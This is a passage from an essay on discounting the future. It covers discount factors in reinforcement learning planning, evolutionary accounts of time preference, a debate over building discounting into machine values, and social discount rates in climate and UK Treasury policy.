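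Chess programs usually score a mate in twenty moves slightly higher than a mate in a hundred, which keeps them from putting off a win indefinitely. Ruoss and colleagues instead counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. A program that uses their score could delay at every move, because mating later scores the same as mating now.

A chess program's preference for quicker wins must be slight, or the program will give up some of its chance of winning to finish sooner. Suppose it can force checkmate in twenty moves, or try for checkmate in five with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. With a discount factor of D per move, it chooses the certain win only if D¹⁵ is above 0.9, which means D is above about 0.993. Above that threshold, discounting only makes the program choose the quicker of two equally certain wins. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement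 Learning* (2025) proves that a similar threshold exists in a small decision problem with three possible policies.

### Two uses of a discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns which actions bring the highest total. Programmers usually multiply a reward that is k steps away by D^k, where D is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Sometimes the discount factor is part of the goal itself, so there is no right answer until it is chosen. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 now and 8 in two steps, while another gives 6 in one step. The first path is better when 1 + 8D² is greater than 6D. This happens when D is below 0.25 or above 0.5, and the second path is better when D is between those values. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern.

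The discount factor can also be a setting that makes a method work better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the task should ideally determine this factor, but that programs with large neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower one, even when the goal involves no discounting. The claim that a program discounts is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the factor belongs to the task or to the method.

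Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the discount factor in the goal from the one used for planning. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two possible actions in every state. The planner estimated the rewards and the effects of each action from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions. It then computed the best plan for its estimated model, using a planning factor between 0 and 0.99. The researchers scored that plan in the true problem with the goal's factor, which was always 0.99.

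The best planning factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, even though a factor of 0.99 matched the goal. The best factor rose as the planner got more data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a statistical model fits chance patterns in a small sample and then predicts badly. With a planning factor of 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors about where its actions lead don't affect its choices. With a factor near 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans could come out best under some forecast, so a wrong forecast could lead the planner to many more bad plans.

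They also proved an upper limit on how much the planner loses. If F is the goal's factor, D the planning factor and R the largest possible reward, the loss is very probably no more than

R × (F − D) / ((1 − F)(1 − D)) + 2R / (1 − D)² × √(L / 2n)

where n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state, and L grows slowly with the number of plans that could be best. The part before the plus sign is the loss from planning too impatiently, and it disappears when D equals F. The part after it comes from faulty forecasts. It contains 1 / (1 − D)², which is 100 for a planning factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99, but it shrinks as n grows. A planner with little data therefore does better with a lower factor.

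The same thing happened when the planner had a correct model but too little time to search it. In a simulated task where a robot collects rock samples, planners tried out 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 random futures. Each did best looking an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number rose with the number of futures. Jiang and colleagues credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with showing in 2009 that a short horizon can help when a planner uses a simplified model, and they added the case of a model estimated from limited data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern.

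This result supports the defender and goes further than he did, because it shows that a short horizon can improve a plan even when computing takes no effort. It also supports the priority claim, because the lower planning factor is better only when judged by the goal's factor, which Jiang and colleagues fixed before any planning began. If they had fixed it at 0, taking the highest immediate reward would have been right however good the forecasts were.

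### Recent results on short and long horizons

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that longer planning horizons involve a trade-off. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a program learned to adjust another program's settings. Larger discount factors covered longer horizons but made learning less stable. Better forecasts don't always justify a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a program's model of its surroundings. Accuracy one step ahead predicted success over short horizons, but at a longer horizon the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so differences in accuracy may not explain the results.

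Programmers who lower the discount factor for convenience can change what a program achieves. Suppose a robot can spend 1 unit of energy on each step as it circles, or spend 12 at once to reach its goal and stop. Without discounting, circling forever uses infinite energy, so the robot goes to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for circling forever is only 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units, which is less than 12, so the robot never reaches the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns of such endless cycles and calls discounting a heuristic that departs dangerously from the true cost in robotics.

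*ProCredit* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in AI models that solve tasks over many turns. With a discount factor of 0.95, the credit a turn gets for a later reward shrinks by 5% with each turn in between. Models trained with discounting took fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks.

Another experiment bears on the claim that agents fail to predict because they are indifferent to the future. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tested agents that could make observations before acting, including a type that gives extra value to information. With a discount factor of 0.9, this type made only about two observations in one task and six in another, the same as ordinary planners. With a factor of 0.99, its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than theirs in the first task and 7 points higher in the second. Only the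 weight given to the future had changed, and at the lower weight the agents did not benefit from valuing information. So agents can fail to look because they care little about the future, as the opponent said, although the weak chess program shows that this failure can also have other causes.

### What natural selection favours

Because an animal has no written discount factor to inspect, biologists and economists have asked which way of treating the future would leave it the most descendants.

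Suppose, ignoring sex and early deaths, that each animal in one lineage has two offspring at age 20 and then dies, while each animal in another does the same at age 30. The early lineage doubles every 20 years and the late one every 30. To keep up, the late breeders would need about 2.8 offspring each. Selection therefore favours animals that act as if later offspring counted for less. But if every animal leaves exactly one offspring, neither lineage grows and the delay makes no difference.

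The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson generalized this in the 2000s. If each animal faces a separate risk of death, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. With no growth and 2% of adults dying each year, the discount rate is about 2%.

Disasters that kill many animals at once increase the reward needed to make waiting to breed worthwhile. Suppose a drought comes in one year out of ten and kills half the animals that are waiting. The average loss is 5% a year, but the size of a lineage depends on its yearly survival rates multiplied together. Halving once in ten years has the same effect as shrinking by about 6.7% every year, so the reward for waiting has to offset that larger loss.

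The anthropologist Alan Rogers had reached a similar rate with a different argument in 1994. He considered a mother who can use a resource now or leave it to her daughter a generation later. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so the resource benefits the mother's genes half as much when the daughter uses it. Rogers argued that selection would make people discount future benefits by half per generation, or about 2.4% a year if a generation is 29 years. He also predicted that young adults would discount more than older people.

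In 2008, Robson and Balázs Szentes published a criticism of Rogers's derivation. His argument also has a conceptual problem, because its factor of one half depends on who uses the resource, not when. A mother who saved the resource for her own later children would have no reason to halve its value.

The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that selection might favour a falling discount rate in animals that, like the go player with two possible risks, don't know their hazard rate. If the possible rates have an average of k, and higher ones are less likely according to an exponential curve, the chance that a reward survives for a time t is

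1 / (1 + kt)

This is the same hyperbolic formula that Gabaix and Laibson derived from poor foresight. With an average hazard of 5% a year, a reward twenty years away keeps half its value. It would keep about 37% if the animal knew the rate was 5%. The exact formula depends on the exponential curve.

These models predict much less impatience than experimenters usually measure. A rate of 2% a year is far below the 28% that Enke and colleagues found even among people who were sure of their answers. Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% a second in the abstract task, and a death rate that high would kill nearly all of them within a minute. Either other causes produce most of the impatience in experiments, or the models leave out something important.

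They also describe which behaviour leaves the most descendants, but not which values produce it. One animal might give full weight to later food and adjust to the risk of losing it, while another might have a fixed discount factor that happens to match the usual risk. They would behave alike in the wild, but if both moved to a safe zoo, only the one that adjusts would become more patient. Estimating risks takes brain tissue and energy, so selection might favour the fixed factor.

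Both sides of the forum exchange accepted that evolution can make discounting the future a basic value. The opponent thought it had often done so in people. He called the evolutionary explanation "somewhat instrumental" but said discounting was no less fundamental for a person born with it.

### Indifference with an origin outside the agent

A designer can deliberately give a machine a short-term goal, as natural selection may have done with animals. Suppose a company's engineers are building a device that waters gardens. They want the gardens to thrive for ten years, but forecasts beyond a week are expensive and unreliable. They could give the device the goal of keeping the garden healthy for ten years, along with a one-week forecast and a rough score for the garden's state after that. Or they could save effort by giving it only the goal of keeping the plants healthy for the next seven days.

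In an ordinary summer, the two devices might water in the same way. But if the weather service provides a free, reliable forecast of a drought in five weeks, the device with the ten-year goal starts to save water. The device with the seven-day goal has no reason to, because its goal doesn't cover anything that far ahead.

In the watering device, the difficulty of prediction has produced fundamental indifference. The device is a stronger case against the non-derivation claim than a person who trains herself not to care, because it never had any concern to lose. Sensible engineers also chose its short horizon for good practical reasons, so the horizon isn't a mistake or an illness. The device refutes the non-derivation claim if the claim is that instrumental considerations can never give rise to fundamental indifference anywhere.

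But no agent in this story reasons from caring about the future to not caring about it. The engineers care about the gardens in ten years' time before and after they build the device, and would change its goal if long forecasts became easy to compute. The device never cared about later years. Unlike the value of penicillin in Yudkowsky's example, its indifference doesn't depend on any belief, so learning that long forecasts are easy to compute gives it no reason to change.

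A program's short planning horizon has a purpose, just as a heart has the purpose of pumping blood, but that purpose is the engineers'. Similarly, a guard dog may love its owner because breeders wanted dogs that would protect people, but it doesn't follow that the dog loves its owner as a means to the breeders' ends.

Natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no goals to reason about. Animals with a short planning horizon may have left more descendants than animals that spent energy on foresight. When biologists call such a trait instrumental, they mean that it helped ancestors reproduce, not that anyone chose it for that reason.

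A person who learns that she inherited her impatience in this way may still decide to resist it. Perhaps she wants to live by values she can defend, and thinks an accident of ancestral death rates is a poor defence. Her reason to resist then comes from another of her values. If she has no such value, learning where her impatience came from gives her no reason to resist it.

### Whether to build discounting into machines

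The defender's main practical worry was that built-in discounting would outlast the reason for it. Suppose engineers give a machine a yearly discount factor of 0.5 because it can't predict much beyond a year. Later it becomes able to predict twenty years ahead. If the factor is one of its basic values, it will still count a util in twenty years as about a millionth of a util today. The defender expected a self-improving machine to preserve its basic values, so better foresight wouldn't remove the problem. He thought designers should instead tell a machine what they want and let it work out how much to allow for risk and uncertainty as it goes along.

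He also thought that machines should make up for human limits rather than copy them. A weather office asks its computer to look three months ahead, and he thought it would be foolish to shorten that period just because most people don't think that far ahead. He expected a very capable machine to have little need to discount the future, because it wouldn't age and would have only a small chance of being destroyed.

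His opponent replied that he had never proposed giving machines a workaround for scarce resources. If people care less about the distant future as a basic value, better forecasts give them no reason to stop, just as a mother who learns more about other people's children doesn't have to stop favouring her own. He wanted a machine to form its values by studying humanity's, so it would discount the future because people do. Its discounting could change as people's did, for example if they began to live much longer. He most opposed a fixed rule that all dates must count equally, which he thought most people would reject.

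The defender's worry is convincing for discounting that only makes up for poor foresight. Designers who care about the distant future would regret building such discounting into a machine's values. Keeping it as a separate planning factor, as Jiang and colleagues did, gives them the benefit without the lasting harm. But the worry doesn't apply to discounting that the designers endorse, because a machine that kept discounting after its forecasts improved would still be doing what they wanted.

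The opponent's plan also has a problem, because a machine that learns from people's choices has to separate their values from their mistakes. If it assumed that the choices in Enke and colleagues' experiments reflected only what people value, it would mistake their trouble with arithmetic for a preference. Asking people what they value would help only if they had already worked it out.

Leaving out the discount factor is still a decision about how much the future counts. A machine that adds up utils without discounting gives every date full weight, and one that adds them up for only ten years gives no weight to anything after that.

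## Public policy and surveys of experts

To add up the costs and benefits of a sea wall, governments also have to decide how much each year counts. Officials usually calculate in money, so they need a yearly rate for discounting it, which economists call the social discount rate. Part of this rate may come from caring less about later people (pure time preference), but the rest does not.

### The Ramsey rule

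The usual formula for the social discount rate goes back to Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving:

social discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. Someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets half as much utility from an extra pound if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

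Suppose δ is 0.1% a year, η is 1 and consumption grows by 1.3% a year, which gives a social discount rate of 1.4%. In a century, people will consume about 3.6 times as much as today, so an extra pound will bring them about 27% as many utils as it brings people today. Pure time preference lowers the pound's value only a little further, to about 25%. If people were going to be poorer, an extra pound would bring them more utils than it brings people today.

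### Stern and Nordhaus

The numbers in this example are roughly those the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate change for the UK government. The economist William Nordhaus, who built DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, used a pure rate of 1.5% and an η of 2. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) lists Stern's central social discount rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%. Stern recommended large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later.

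A unit of welfare a century from now counts for about 0.90 of a unit today at Stern's pure discount rate, and about 0.23 at Nordhaus's. But Stern thought that all generations should count equally, and chose 0.1% to allow for the yearly chance that some disaster wipes out humanity. His 0.90 is therefore roughly the chance that anyone will be there to benefit.

The pure rate accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two social discount rates, or a little under half. The remaining 1.7 points come from η and growth. The table shows what $1 million of climate damage in a hundred years is worth today under each combination:

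| Pure rate | η × g | Social discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1.3% (Stern) | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1.3% (Stern) | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 3.0% (Nordhaus) | 3.1% | $47,000 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 3.0% (Nordhaus) | 4.5% | $12,000 |

Changing only the pure rate divides the value by about four, and changing only the allowance for growing wealth divides it by about five.

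Stern's and Nordhaus's recommendations also depended on how much damage they expected from warming and how expensive they thought it would be to cut emissions. To isolate the effect of discounting, Nordhaus put Stern's values for both the pure rate, δ, and η into his own model, and the best carbon price became many times higher. When he kept Stern's pure rate but raised η until the model matched market returns again, the best policy was almost the same as his original one. So discounting could produce most of the disagreement, but a low pure rate alone could not.

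### Ethical argument or market behaviour

Stern relied on the ethical case for temporal neutrality. Nordhaus chose his parameter values so that his model would match the returns people earn on investments. He argued that if other investments earn 4.5%, a government that accepts 1.4% from climate policy leaves future generations poorer than they need to be.

Market returns alone don't determine the pure rate. Suppose investments return 4.5% and consumption grows by 1.5%. If the Ramsey rule holds, the pure rate is 3% if η is 1, 1.5% if η is 2, and zero if η is 3. An economist has to choose η before she can work out the pure rate, and she also faces the general difficulty of telling people's values from their mistakes.

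Even an exact estimate of time preference from market interest rates would show only how much today's savers care about later consumption, mostly their own and their families'. People born in 2100 have no influence on today's interest rates. To use the savers' rate in public policy, a government must also decide that savers' preferences should count. James C. Robinson distinguishes two reasons for using such a rate: the return the money could earn elsewhere and respect for citizens' own time preferences. These reasons lead to the same rate only in special circumstances, so a government usually has to choose between them. The market method therefore takes its weight on the future from people's existing preferences and doesn't derive it from facts about investment.

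A believer in temporal neutrality should still accept Nordhaus's point about better investments. If a government can help the people of 2100 more by investing in something other than climate policy, it should do that, as long as those people will receive the proceeds.

### Counting risk and opportunity cost separately

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that governments should count risk and opportunity cost directly, rather than treat them as reasons to discount for time.

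Later effects are often less certain, but uncertainty doesn't grow at the same rate for everything. A leak from buried waste in 200 years may be almost certain, while next year's sales of a new train ticket may be very hard to predict. An official who discounts both at a fixed yearly rate will make the leak look unlikely or unimportant.

Opportunity cost works similarly. Suppose a policy will injure people in a century, and $1 million would compensate them. At 3% interest, the government can provide this by setting aside about $52,000 today. The sum is small because it earns interest, not because the injuries matter less. If the government spends the $52,000 on something else, the victims suffer the full harm and get no compensation. Money also can't fully compensate people for some injuries, and some benefits can't be invested to earn interest, such as the afternoons people would have spent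 in a beautiful valley that a motorway destroys.

One can reply that the choice is only bookkeeping. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury, points out that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits. For example, an official can allow for a steady yearly risk of failure in either the rate or the benefits. Cowen and Parfit's advice matters most when risks don't grow steadily, or when officials have forgotten what each part of the rate was for.

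### What the experts recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 researchers who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked each to imagine advising an international organization on public projects that would affect later generations. The researchers were to give single values, for a period of more than a hundred years, for each part of the Ramsey rule, the risk-free interest rate, and the social discount rate they would recommend. They were also asked for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with, and how much weight governments should give to ethics versus market returns. Of those contacted, 185 gave numerical answers.

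| Question | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (% a year) | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 0 to 8 |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth (% a year) | 1.6 | 1.70 | 0.91 | −2 to 5 |
| Recommended social discount rate (% a year) | 2 | 2.27 | 1.62 | 0 to 10 |
| Weight on ethics (%) | 70 | 61.5 | 28.6 | 0 to 100 |

The most common pure rate of time preference was zero, and 38% of experts gave 0.1% or less. A unit of well-being a century from now counts for about 0.61 of a unit today at the median rate, about 0.33 at the mean rate, and less than 0.0005 at the highest rate, 8%.

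The experts agreed much more about the social discount rate. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer accepted Stern's rate of 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's rate of 4.5% (31%).

People can agree on the social discount rate while disagreeing about how much the future matters. Suppose one expert chooses a pure rate of time preference of zero, an η of 1.25 and a growth forecast of 1.6%, while another chooses a pure rate of 1%, an η of 1 and a forecast of 1%. Both arrive at 2%. But the first gives full weight to a unit of well-being a century from now, while the second gives it a weight of about 0.37. If both came to expect no growth, the first would stop discounting and the second would continue at 1%.

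Most experts didn't follow the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's answers into the formula, the average result was 3.48%, well above the average recommendation. Only 36 experts recommended exactly the rate the formula gave. Experts whose pure rate was one percentage point higher recommended a social discount rate only about a third of a point higher. Many commented that they had also considered uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods, which are reasons for a lower rate. Others recommended a higher rate because of what the money could earn elsewhere.

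An expert can be more confident about the social discount rate than about its parts. This doesn't refute the priority claim, because once she has settled growth, η and the allowances for risk, her recommended rate implies some pure rate of time preference, whether or not she started from it.

The survey has some weaknesses. Only about 30% of the researchers contacted gave numbers. Europeans were more likely to reply than others, and they recommended lower rates on average (1.91% against 2.60%). Going by the overall trend, an expert who relied only on ethics would recommend a rate about two percentage points lower than one who relied only on market returns.

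Economists have no special training in ethics, so the same researchers later surveyed philosophers. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2023) reports strong support among the philosophers for a social discount rate of 2%. When the researchers put each group's views into an updated version of DICE, both sets of views supported climate policies in line with the United Nations targets. But the two groups disagreed about how climate policy should take account of the ethics of later generations' welfare. The sample included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

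### Official practice in the United Kingdom

The UK Treasury publishes its rates in a manual called the Green Book. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition, the standard rate for short-term proposals is 3.5%, after inflation. It has three parts:

0.5% pure time preference + 1 × 2% growth + 1% catastrophic risk = 3.5%

The Treasury discounts health benefits at 1.5%. This rate leaves out the allowance for growing wealth, because the value of a healthy year doesn't fall as people get richer the way the value of an extra pound does.

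For longer projects, the standard discount rate falls to 3% in years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years. The total therefore excludes harm in year 126, although a pure time preference rate of 0.5% would give a unit of wellbeing in that year a weight of about 0.53.

In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended lowering the growth forecast to 1.5%, because the existing figure was based on the years 1949 to 1999. They also raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which make saving more worthwhile. The formula then gave 1.875%. They compared this with a survey, international guidelines and the yields on inflation-protected government bonds, which ranged from 1.7% to 2.2%, and settled on 2%. They added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical public project, which gave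 a standard rate of 3%.

Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. They acknowledge that some views of welfare require a rate of zero, and that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. They could use records of past growth to correct the growth forecast, but they could not use any similar record to determine how much a unit of welfare in 2126 ought to count. More information about the economy changed the other parts of the formula but not the rate of pure time preference, as one would expect from the priority and non-derivation claims.

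Officials currently repeat the calculation for very long projects with a pure rate of time preference of zero. Freeman and Groom would instead have officials publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. Someone would still have to decide how much the later years count before choosing a project, but the decision would be easier to see.

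On 4 September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, the Treasury announced that it would cut the standard discount rate to 3% and publish full details with the budget on 28 October. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £51,000 today under the existing schedule, and would be worth about £78,000 under the one Freeman and Groom propose. Both schedules use the same rate of pure time preference, so the whole increase comes from other assumptions.

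### Comparisons that hold at many rates

Officials can sometimes choose between projects without settling on a discount rate, for example when two sea walls cost the same but one prevents twice as much damage every year.

In *Robust longterm comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses comparisons that don't depend on the exact discount rate. In a similar case, one policy lowers the risk of human extinction this year by two in a thousand and another lowers it by one in a thousand. The first adds twice as much to the chance of the same future, so it is better however steeply one discounts that future, provided that the future is worth having, its discounted value is finite and the policies are otherwise alike.

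These comparisons work because the effects of both options follow the same pattern over time. Suppose one sea wall prevents £1 million of damage a year from next year onwards, and a second prevents £2 million a year but starts working thirty years later. If both last forever, the second is better at discount rates below about 2.3%, such as Stern's 1.4%, and the first is better at higher rates, such as Nordhaus's 4.5%. An official who is sure that the right rate lies between 1% and 2% can therefore choose the second wall. But she may need a more exact rate to decide whether to build it at all or spend the money on hospital beds for this winter.
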